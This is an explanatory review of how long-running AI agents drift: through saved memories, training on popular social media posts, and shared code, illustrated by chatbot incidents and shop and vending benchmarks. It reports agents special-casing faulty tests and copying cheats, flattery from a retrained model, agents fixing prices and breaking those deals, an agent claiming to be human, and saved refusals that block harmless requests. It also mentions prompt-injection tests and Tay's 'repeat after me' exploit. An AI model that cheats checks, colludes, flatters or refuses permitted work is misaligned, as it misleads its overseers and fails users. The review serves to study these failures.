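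Many of the 40 scenes didn't require memory, so the researchers added five that did. In one, a character needed a trivia answer from a friend whom the character had helped in an earlier quiz. The human player reminded the friend of the favour and got the answer. The models stayed in character, but their goal scores dropped to between 6.6 and 6.9, while people's scores held steady. GPT-4o scored 5.9 without any memory, so although the models were consistent again, the summaries had helped them learn only a little from the people they met.

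The scoring probably exaggerates the decline in believability. GPT-4 checked each performance for eight kinds of mistake and took off five points for each, so two mistakes reduced a perfect score to zero. A human annotator who reviewed a sample of 400 of these deductions disagreed with 72. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may keep long histories apart more reliably. Even so, Goel and Zhu's experiment, unlike the others, includes a group of people who went through the same encounters and did not drift.

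### From tasks to news

The agents in these studies gained their experience from tasks such as using websites, repairing code, serving customers and acting out social scenes. None of them followed the news for months, so we can only infer that the results apply to an agent on a news stream. That inference is reasonable for some of the politics agent's work. A note like "sent the letter without asking, member was pleased" resembles the notes that made other agents more willing to act. But "Maas replaced Hartog, day 9" describes no action, and if the proposed cause is right, thousands of such notes should barely change how cautious the agent is.

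One result suggests that unrelated text might matter. Al-Tawaha and colleagues filled agents' memory files with up to 20,000 tokens of routine conversations between software developers. The agents then became more likely to expose passwords in 20 unrelated tasks, although the risky note stayed the same. With GPT-5.4, the number of tasks in which this happened reached two in one agent program and six in another. This seems to conflict with the results for padded prompts, which hardly changed anything. However, the conversations were about settings and services and may have made handling passwords look routine, an effect that news about elections might not have.

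How an agent's behaviour changes also depends on what it reads. Liu and colleagues let agents use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours, and some of the agents rewrote the file that held their core instructions. The researchers gave one rewritten file to four models and tested them with 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. The attack success rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent for Qwen3-32B, and attacks succeeded on one to three fewer pages for the other three models. About a quarter of the posts the researchers sampled were about safety or attacks, which may be why the agents became more careful. Only one of the four models had written the file itself, so the test doesn't show how the others would have changed on their own. Training a model's weights on posts is a separate cause of drift.

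### Saving refusals as well

Saved successes may make an agent too willing to act, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether saving refusals would help. They mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agents' experience and compared memories that kept only refusals of these tasks, only cases in which the agent had carried them out, or both. Saving only completed harmful tasks made agents more compliant with new harmful requests. Saving refusals, alone or together with completed tasks, largely prevented this increase.

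But the agents with saved refusals also completed fewer harmless tasks. This is probably the same mechanism in reverse. The harness retrieves notes by similarity, and a harmful request can look much like a harmless one. If the politics agent has saved "declined to give out the minister's address", it may retrieve that note and refuse when a member asks for the ministry's address. In the household tests, agents that saved both kinds of record did less harm than those that saved only completed harmful tasks, and completed more harmless tasks than those that saved only refusals.

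Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. If saved refusals lower compliance with harmful requests from 50 to 35 per cent, they prevent one or two harmful acts. If they also lower success on harmless requests by five percentage points, about 50 ordinary tasks fail. The trade-off may be worthwhile for an agent that can move money, but probably not for one that only drafts briefings for a person to check.

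The remedy also requires the agent to recognise harmful requests. In the experiment, the researchers controlled which records entered the memory, but a deployed agent that wrongly carries out a harmful request would probably save it as a success, the kind of record that did the most damage in the experiment. A person or a separate program could check records before the agent saves them.

A more precise note might avoid some of the lost tasks. The politics agent could record that it declined to give out the minister's home address because the address was private and it did not know who was asking. Neither reason would apply to a later request for the ministry's public address. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether recording such reasons reduces needless refusals. The reasons could also get lost, since the puzzle experiments showed that a model rewriting its notes can drop the conditions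 under which a lesson applies. The agent should therefore keep the original record unedited.

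## Drift from social media posts and user reactions

A social media feed shows an agent only a sample of what people post, and the platform chooses much of that sample by how many people react. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023, of which 43 per cent had no reactions and fewer than 3 per cent had more than 500. A feed ranked by popularity consists mostly of posts from the second group.

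This selection can mislead an agent even when every post is sincere. Suppose the politics agent follows reactions to a pension reform. A share q of all posts are furious, and the platform is k times as likely to show a furious post as a calm one. The furious share of the feed is then

qk / (qk + 1 − q)

With q = 0.1 and k = 5, the angry share of the feed is 0.5 / 1.4, or 36 per cent. An agent that assumes its feed is representative of users would report more than three times the actual level of anger.

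People also copy posts, as they did with the rumour about Piet Maas, and often write posts to persuade. AI agents now write posts too. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reviews research which found that 18.4 per cent of posts on Moltbook, the social network for agents, contain language that urges action. All this material can reach an agent as training text, as a reward signal or as text in its context, and each route has caused different problems.

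### Training on short, popular posts

Xing and colleagues tested whether further training on such posts damages a model. They released the study in October 2025 and later revised it, now calling it a pilot. Starting from about a million posts, they defined junk in two ways:

- **Engagement:** junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions.
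- **Quality:** GPT-4o-mini read each post and labelled it junk if it contained things like conspiracy theories, clickbait or boasts about a perfect life. Posts that it judged accurate and thoughtful served as the control. Human annotators agreed with its labels in 76 per cent of cases.

Every training set had 1.22 million tokens, so the amount of text cannot explain the differences. The politics agent reads that much in two and a half days. The researchers trained four models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, to predict the next token of the posts. They then trained each model on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers, because training on raw text makes a model worse at following instructions.

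The table shows how Llama 3 8B's results changed as the share of junk, defined by engagement, rose. The reasoning test consists of school science questions, with a prompt to think step by step. The long-text score averages 13 tasks on texts of about 4,000 tokens, and one of these tasks, finding the most common words, has its own row. The last row gives GPT-4o's rating of how far the model went along with harmful requests, so lower is better.

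| Test | Before | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Long texts, average | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Common words | 91.8 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| Harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |

A training set with one-fifth junk did hardly more harm than one with none. Llama was also the most sensitive of the four models, so its results make the effect look larger than it usually was. These are the scores after training on control posts and after training on junk:

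| Model | Reasoning, engagement | Long texts, engagement | Reasoning, quality | Long texts, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 76.6 → 67.7 | 93.8 → 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 → 83.5 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 88.6 → 86.0 | 93.6 → 92.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 → 86.4 | 94.1 → 93.3 | 90.4 → 89.7 | 95.4 → 95.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 → 31.4 | 67.8 → 47.6 | 41.3 → 41.0 | 74.4 → 71.3 |

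All 16 comparisons favour the control posts, but some of the differences under the quality definition are too small to mean much. A post's popularity and length mattered more than whether GPT-4o-mini classified it as junk.

### Skipped steps, and what popularity stands for

After training on popular short posts, Llama failed 501 of 1,172 science questions, and in 75 per cent of these failures it answered without reasoning first, despite being prompted to do so. When the researchers selected junk posts for shortness alone, the model failed 402 questions and skipped its reasoning in 30 per cent of them, so the shortness of the posts explains some of the habit but not all of it.

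Selecting posts for popularity alone cut reasoning accuracy by 16.6 points compared with selecting unpopular posts, while selecting for shortness alone cut it by 10.0 points. On long texts, the losses were 13.7 points for popularity and 16.9 points for shortness.

The model never saw how many likes a post had, so the effect of popularity must come from something in the text. Xing and colleagues found that the popular short posts were angrier, more negative and more often about the writer than the control posts. They consider these features possible causes, but they did not vary them one at a time. They did rule out repetition and a limited vocabulary, since the popular short posts contained fewer duplicates than the control posts and had as varied a vocabulary.

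### How much of the damage comes from junk?

Llama also got worse after training on the control posts, so further training of any kind causes part of the decline. To measure this effect, the researchers added two comparisons with the same number of tokens, one using ordinary web text from the standard C4 collection and the other using a random sample of posts.

| Test | Before | Long, ignored posts | Ordinary web text | Random posts | Short, popular posts |
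|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 66.6 | 66.8 | 57.2 |
| Long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 76.4 | 71.0 |
| Harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 75.2 | 83.1 | 88.8 |

Llama lost 20 points on reasoning with junk and 10.6 with ordinary web text. The control posts did unusually little harm, so the headline gap of 14.9 points between junk and control posts is larger than the 9.4-point gap between junk and web text. On long texts, web text did little damage but random posts did a lot. A developer could therefore cause this problem without picking out viral posts, because about half of all posts in the collection are short.

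The effect also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. With a rate ten times lower, the gap between junk and control on long texts shrank from 18.7 to 4.3 points. With a rate ten times higher, the model lost most of its ability on long texts with either kind of post, scoring 40.3 after control posts and 11.6 after junk.

The personality results are the weakest part of the study. The researchers used TRAIT, a multiple-choice test adapted from questionnaires for people, in which the model chooses what to do in described situations. When junk was defined by engagement, Llama's psychopathy score was 39.7 after control posts and 75.7 after junk. When junk was defined by quality, the score was 25.8 with no junk, 9.3 with 80 per cent junk and 46.1 with 100 per cent, which is hard to explain as an effect of the amount of junk. The narcissism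 score fell slightly. In Qwen3 4B, junk training lowered the psychopathy score from 21.5 to 2.1. Xing and colleagues defend the test on the grounds that it measures decisions instead of self-descriptions and gives stable results when the wording changes. But a test that predicts people's behaviour may not predict a model's, and a model that has become worse at reading questions may choose different options for that reason alone.

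### Why the damage was hard to undo

The researchers then tried to repair Llama by having it criticise and correct its own answers, but this raised its error rate. Criticism from the stronger GPT-4o-mini brought skipped reasoning back to about the original level after six rounds, although some of the improvement may come from the knowledge in the criticism.

Retraining on 50,000 instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, helped more than training on clean web text. The junk had lowered scores by 20.0 points on reasoning and 22.9 points on long texts. The best repaired models were still 17.3 points below the original on reasoning and 9 points below it on long texts, so the repair recovered most of the loss on long texts but very little on reasoning.

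Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is deeply internalised. Their own comparison is a reason for caution, because training on 1.22 million tokens of C4 lowered an undamaged Llama's reasoning score by more than 10 points. It isn't surprising, then, that more C4 failed to restore a damaged Llama's score. Two common kinds of retraining didn't repair a small model in this experiment, but a better method might.

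### Larger models and other junk

No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment, but Xing and colleagues also trained one larger model, Llama 3 70B, on the popular short posts. Its accuracy on the harder science questions, when it was not prompted to reason, fell from 57.8 to 52.7 per cent. They reported no results for this model trained on control posts, so the extra training itself may have caused part of the drop.

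In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found contrary evidence in models trained from scratch. They used samples of the web archive Common Crawl, with and without the usual quality filters. On a sample of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million weights eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of five filtered versions. Even pages with their words in random order helped if the model was large enough and trained for long enough. They mainly measured how well the models predicted other text, so their results provide little evidence about safety.

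The two studies can both be right. A model trained from scratch learns from junk mixed with other text, while Xing and colleagues trained a finished model only on posts and tested it soon afterwards. Llama scored near normal when one-fifth of the data was junk, which fits this explanation. If it holds, a developer who updates a model from a live feed should mix in plenty of other text, but nobody has tested such a mixture over months of updates.

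### Screening posts by engagement

Xing and colleagues suggest screening training text by social engagement, but their definition of junk would remove the wrong posts if applied to them one at a time. "Piet Maas is the new finance minister" has fewer than 30 tokens and would probably collect 500 reactions within hours on day 9, so it counts as junk, while a long rant that nobody liked counts as control text. The definition describes how thousands of posts together affect a model's habits and doesn't help an agent decide which post to read or believe.

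A filter of this kind also has to wait for reactions to accumulate. *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026) followed 5,158 posts on X for two days and found that 77 per cent had reached their 48-hour total of reactions by hour 23. Waiting a day for the count to settle is practical for a developer who retrains a model every week, but not for an agent that has to answer a member's question within the hour.

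The kind of reaction a post receives may be more useful than the total number. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) compared posts on X that had drawn the same amount of engagement. Replies made up 33.0 per cent of the engagement on low-credibility posts and 46.4 per cent on high-credibility ones, because people more often shared low-credibility posts without comment. These figures are averages, so they could justify checking a much-shared post before using it, but not rejecting it. The signal would also stop working if people who spread false claims began to add automated replies.

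### Three chatbots that went wrong in public

Of the three incidents people often cite as examples of AI systems that learned bad behaviour from users, only one clearly involved training on users' reactions.

| System | What changed |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, March 2016 | Not fully explained, but some of its posts only repeated users' words |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights, in one update by the company |
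| xAI's Grok, July 2025 | Instructions, which made it imitate the posts in its context |

Tay was a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, advertised on its website with the line "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, 2016). Within 24 hours, users had got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), where its vice-president Peter Lee admitted a critical oversight that had left Tay open to a specific attack. According to the Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper, users found that Tay would repeat whatever they wrote after "repeat after me". Repeating a message requires no learning, since the words are already in the context. Microsoft did not explain how many of the other posts came from stored conversations or changed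 weights, so Tay is poor evidence about continual learning.

GPT-4o is a clearer case. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a retrained version that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that it had combined several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Suppose that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w, the candid answer's lead is

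(0.8 + 0.5w) − (0.6 + 0.9w) = 0.2 − 0.4w

and flattery wins once w exceeds 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they show how a signal that is useful in small amounts can reverse what the model learns.

OpenAI's automatic tests and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. The trial relied largely on ratings, preferences and usage, so it could miss much the same problems as the new reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update. It changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and the next day began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. In its first statement, which a user quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. As with Cursor's Composer, the company trained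 the model on many users' pooled reactions and then froze the weights. GPT-4o did not learn to flatter during its conversations, although OpenAI found that saved memories made the flattery worse in some cases.

On 7 July 2025, an update to a program around Grok's model added old instructions to its prompt but left the model itself unchanged, according to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Under these instructions, Grok was to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, keep its reply engaging and not be afraid of offending people. Over the next 16 hours, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI tested the instructions separately and concluded that they had made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) also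 quotes xAI's description of the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

That account may be incomplete. Fortune (2025) and the fact-checking site PolitiFact reported that days earlier, xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Either way, xAI could end the behaviour by editing Grok's instructions.

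The next incident was closer to a feedback loop. xAI released Grok 4 that same week. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. xAI fixed this by instructing the model not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity (Willison, 2025). The agent had saved nothing, but its earlier output was still on the public web, where a newer model found it. An agent that posts on social media should therefore check whether a source is repeating the agent's own words.

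### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's work, so they can also pick up bad examples from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. For example, the test might expect 7 for an input whose correct result was 8, so a correct program would fail. The instructions told agents to report faulty tests and forbade special treatment of test inputs. An agent cheated if it broke the rule against special treatment, for example by writing a line that returned 7 for that input.

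Seven per cent of agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' code from the previous round, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The agents' weights stayed fixed throughout, but the shared file worked as a common memory, so one bad entry reached every agent that opened it.

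Vaid considers two explanations. The label may signal that the rule doesn't really apply, or the code may show agents how to pass. There is evidence for both. With no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty file without that statement. But most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected". When an AI reviewer judged the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Rejecting a cheat therefore doesn't reliably stop other agents from cheating if they can still read the code.

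The models differed widely. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The ranking may therefore depend on the model version or the task.

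Whether this counts as behavioural drift depends on how long it lasts. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the file for that problem was empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, slightly above the comparison group's 32 per cent. Most of the effect evidently depended on the conversation or the shared file, not the notes.

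Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the round after the first cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, while the rest cheated 2 per cent of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence than the earlier ones, because neighbours may have cheated for a shared reason, such as a problem that encouraged cheating. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

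Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest agent named the faulty test in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one already labelled "accepted". In the networks, warnings held cheating after three rounds to 12 per cent instead of 30 per cent. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests.

Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. A team of politics agents could plausibly copy a colleague's briefing with an invented quotation if an editor had approved it, but the experiments don't test this.

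### What agents pick up from one another's posts

Moltbook lets researchers observe agents outside the laboratory. The site opened in late January 2026, and its homepage soon listed more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Many of these agents also work as personal assistants or programmers, so habits they acquire on Moltbook could affect people outside the site.

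*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. Agents posted more after one of their posts had drawn many upvotes, and their later posts moved away from the character in their profiles, which looks like drift caused by social reward. Hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in the replies, although agents seldom escalated a quarrel and usually stopped replying.

*Form Without Function* (2026) supports a more sceptical reading. It found that votes carried little signal, that agents hardly ever argued and that much of the engagement was automatic. Agents' behaviour changed overnight when the platform changed its firm rules, but they largely ignored softer guidance. An agent that posts more after an upvote may be following an instruction to stay active, or its owner may have seen the success and edited the profile or prompt. Neither study could assign upvotes at random or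 compare an agent with a frozen copy of itself, so neither can separate these causes. In the one controlled test on Moltbook, described earlier, the agents' rewritten instructions made models slightly harder to attack.

If upvotes influence agents, a small share of posts has most of that influence. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* cites a finding that the top tenth of Moltbook posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes. An agent that learned from popular posts there would learn from a small, unrepresentative sample.

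Training on machine-written posts poses a further problem. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) trained small models in a chain, each on text that the previous one had written. The text became less varied with each generation, and selecting the most probable sentences sped up the loss. Fresh human text stopped the decline, as did keeping the old text and adding to it. Developers who update models from social media therefore have good reason to keep an archive of earlier human writing, since it is becoming harder to tell which new posts a person wrote.

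## Testing agents over weeks of replayed events

Most experiments described so far lasted hours, or gave the agent weeks of experience in a single prompt. Researchers can observe an agent over weeks by having it work among real people, placing it in an invented world, or replaying recorded events to it on a simulated clock.

| | Live deployment | Invented world | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Complete | Limited by the designer's imagination | Real events, but only those that somebody recorded |
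| Repeatability | None, because the same week never comes back | Unlimited | Good until newer models have trained on the events |
| Cost | Real time, real money and people to supervise | Model calls, plus building the world | Model calls, plus collecting and dating the archive |
| Can the agent change what happens next? | Yes | Only in ways the designer has provided for | No |

### Real shops and simulated ones

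The best-known live test is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's office in 2025. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, the agent could take notes, search the web and message customers on Slack. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that it at first lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into steep discounts. A year later it was doing much better. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said in Fortune's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) that he doubted humans could improve on it by much.

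Other live tests have gone worse. In December 2025, an agent running a kiosk at the Wall Street Journal ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Andon Labs also gave an agent $100,000 to run a shop in San Francisco with human employees. In August 2026 it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had forgotten the policy it wrote. A month later the shop was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

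Live tests are useful for finding failures, but they make it hard to isolate the causes. The office shop may have improved because of a better model, better instructions or customers who had tired of tricking it, and nobody can rerun that year with only one of these changed.

Researchers can restart a simulation as often as necessary. In Vending-Bench 2, also from Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Inc. Russia reported that Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in the summer of 2026, from a starting balance of $500. The record is about 18 per cent of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, a figure cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) found that performance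 often deteriorated over a long run even though each task was very simple.

In a competitive version, several agents run vending machines side by side. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it cut its price too. Over six runs, Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. A recording could not have tested this behavior, because the agents were responding to each other's moves. But the models knew they were in a simulation, so they may behave differently in a real shop. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer business simulation, points out that a final balance reveals little about why an agent did well or badly.

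Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *SentinelBench*, used an invented world to study waiting. They built imitations of ten web applications and 100 tasks such as watching a jobs page and applying when a new post mentions a certain skill. In 20 of the tasks, the awaited event never happens. GPT-5.4 had either an ordinary sleep tool or a tool that checked the page every second and consulted the model only when something had changed. With tasks stretched to 40 minutes, the results were:

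| | Sleep tool | Tool that waits for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 56 of 100 | 69 of 100 |
| Median cost per task | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 38.9 seconds | 54.8 seconds |

In the shorter, ten-minute version, agents with the sleep tool often slept for only five to ten seconds at a time, or not at all, and sometimes gave up before the event. Maldaner and colleagues scheduled the events at random times, which they count as a limitation. An agent on a real stream can learn when news usually arrives, but that knowledge would not help in this test.

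### Eight tasks from recorded data

Replaying recorded events preserves the regularities in them. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents eight tasks built from recorded news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts. The tasks, released in October 2026, use only data from March 2026 or later. The agent sees only what was public at the current simulated time, and the clock advances only when the agent waits.

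| Task | What the agent has to do | Length | When it earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout news | Warn that a price on the prediction market Polymarket is about to jump, and in which direction | 4 weeks | In the 24 hours before the jump |
| Forecasts | Maintain probabilities for 60 questions | 31 days | Continuously, until each question closes |
| Resolution | Announce that events have settled a question | 45 days | Most at the moment of the decision |
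| Popularity | Recommend new Reddit posts that will draw 50 comments within a day | 30 days | Full credit at posting, none after six hours |
| Daily digest | List ten popular posts from the day before | 30 days | Once a day |
| Price check | Report the prices of three assets | 14 days | Every hour |
| Filings | Enter companies' new reports in a web form | 2 months | Before the stock exchange next opens |
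| Broker account | Place protective orders after trades and answer demands for funds | 14 days | Within two or four hours |

The resolution task comes closest to the politics agent's problem on day 16, when the rumour about Piet Maas appeared. The agent reads the news without seeing market prices and may make one claim per question, which it cannot withdraw. If a correct claim comes h hours from the true moment of decision, its credit is

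e^(−h/12) if early, e^(−h/48) if late

A claim made one day early scores 0.14 and one made a day late scores 0.61, so the scoring rewards an agent that waits for confirmation. A claim that Maas had resigned would have scored zero, because he never resigned.

The agent received an update on its spending each simulated day, and every run had a spending limit that ended it early if reached. Jin and colleagues therefore chose models cheap enough to run for weeks: GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3.7-Plus, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They left out stronger models such as GPT-5.6 Sol where a cheaper one already used up $20 in a single run, so the results don't describe the best models available.

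### Three ways to decide when to wake

An agent that consulted its model every minute for a month would soon run out of money. Jin and colleagues compared three ways of deciding when the agent wakes. With the sleep tool, the agent picks a time and the clock jumps to it. With a watcher, the agent writes a small program that runs without the model and wakes the agent when, for example, a headline contains "rate cut". With cron, named after a standard scheduling program, the harness wakes the agent on a fixed timetable, such as every six hours, and the agent can add more times.

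The logs for one Polymarket question, whether the US Federal Reserve would make no rate cuts in 2026, show how this works. On 6 March, after a weak jobs report, the market's probability dropped from 18.7 to 11.2 per cent, starting at 13:41. GPT-5.6 Luna did the following:

- **Sleep:** it woke at midnight, warned of a rise, and slept until the next midnight.
- **Watcher:** it had noted that jobs data were due, set a program to wake it at noon, and correctly warned of a fall.
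- **Cron:** the timetable woke it at 12:05, and it warned of a rise.

GPT-5.6 Terra did better with the sleep tool. At midnight it set its alarm for 13:40, and it warned of a fall one minute before the price moved. That success depended on the simulated clock, which stops while the model works. A live agent that needed two minutes to search and write would have been too late. Planning ahead for the jobs report was also rare, happening in only four runs of the two GPT models, none of them with cron.

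### No method was best everywhere

The table gives average scores for two of the stronger models. A perfect score is 100, and forecasts can score below zero.

| Task | Terra: sleep | Terra: watcher | Terra: cron | Qwen: sleep | Qwen: watcher | Qwen: cron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout news | 10.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 13.5 |
| Forecasts | 16.6 | 34.2 | −5.4 | 14.1 | −15.1 | −0.1 |
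| Resolution | 11.5 | 16.8 | 15.3 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 13.0 |
| Popularity | 37.6 | 65.1 | 18.8 | 23.9 | 26.3 | 38.7 |
| Daily digest | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Price check | 99.4 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 89.6 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Filings | 23.3 | 70.9 | 83.1 | 64.0 | 74.1 | 85.2 |
| Broker account | 71.4 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 90.0 | 65.5 | 71.7 |

The best method depended on the task and sometimes on the model. In the popularity task, cron was Terra's worst method and Qwen's best. Scores for breakout news and resolution were low throughout, and no model averaged above 20 on either. The low breakout news scores are unsurprising, since the agent has to anticipate a market in which people bet money. The low resolution scores are more worrying for an agent that follows the news, because it only has to recognise that something has already happened.

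Frequent waking harmed the forecasts. Seven of the eight models scored lower with cron, which woke agents most often, than with sleep. With cron, agents repeatedly moved their forecasts closer to a certain yes or no, and overconfidence lowers the expected score. GPT-5.5 made the same mistake in the earlier forecasting test, when its archive had stopped growing. An agent that wakes every few hours should therefore be free to leave its forecast unchanged.

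For routine work, a watcher program or a cron schedule often worked better than the sleep tool. Two weeks of hourly price checks cost GPT-5.6 Luna an average of one cent with a watcher and $6.31 with the sleep tool, because a finished program can report prices without calling the model. But a faulty program repeats its error every hour, which may be why Luna's scores with watchers varied so much between runs. On filings, agents with the sleep tool sometimes skipped whole days. Cron did better there partly because the researchers set a minimum schedule that the agent could not change.

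Jin and colleagues also report that cron was significantly better than sleep for the broker account. Their published averages don't support this, since sleep was ahead for four of the eight models, including both GPT models and Qwen.

Repeating a run with the same model and waking method often gave a very different score. On all eight tasks, these differences accounted for more of the variation among the five strongest models than the model, the waking method or the combination of the two. Scores on some tasks varied less between repeated runs with cron. On price checks, the standard deviation was 4.7 points with cron and 27.5 with sleep.

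Some of this variation comes from single decisions, such as whether to send one alert, and would average out over a longer test. The rest comes from decisions that affect everything afterwards, and Jin and colleagues treat it as a real property of long-running agents rather than as noise.

### An agent that slept for three weeks

In one run of the daily digest, Claude Haiku 4.5 delivered its lists normally for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver all the missing lists on the last day. The harness discards old parts of a long conversation but always keeps the instruction, so the agent still had its instruction to deliver a list every day. This counts as behavioural drift here because nothing in the instruction or the stream justified the change. Haiku averaged 42.4 on this task with sleep and 95.6 with cron.

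A schedule can't prevent every such lapse. In another run, cron woke an agent on time, but the agent decided to wait until the comments had settled and so missed its notifications.

Other agents were poor from the start and never improved. In the popularity task, agents with the sleep tool usually chose an interval at the beginning and kept it, and the median interval changed by less than an hour from week to week. One Qwen run woke every 12 hours and scored 5.5, while runs that woke every six hours scored 38. The interval alone doesn't explain the gap. If posts arrive evenly and the agent recommends them when it next wakes, going from six hours to 12 only halves the average credit for a popular post, from 0.5 to 0.25. The 12-hour agent probably also chose its posts badly. In another Qwen run, cron woke the agent on time throughout, but the agent did nothing each time.

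These agents failed to learn rather than drifting, since their behaviour never changed. Within a day, each could have seen which posts had become popular and how late its own recommendations had been.

### What feedback achieved

Jin and colleagues tried two ways of using such outcomes. With outcome memory, a program added a note to the agent's context after each day, listing its past choices, what had happened, and figures such as the number of false alarms. With best-of-three, three agents started together, and each day only the choices of the one with the best record so far counted. To save money, the researchers dropped weaker agents on days 2 and 7. Scores on the popularity task were:

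| Model and waking method | No feedback | Memory | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, sleep | 43.3 | 37.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, watcher | 38.2 | 51.1 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, cron | 41.9 | 52.1 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, sleep | 23.9 | 37.9 | 32.1 |
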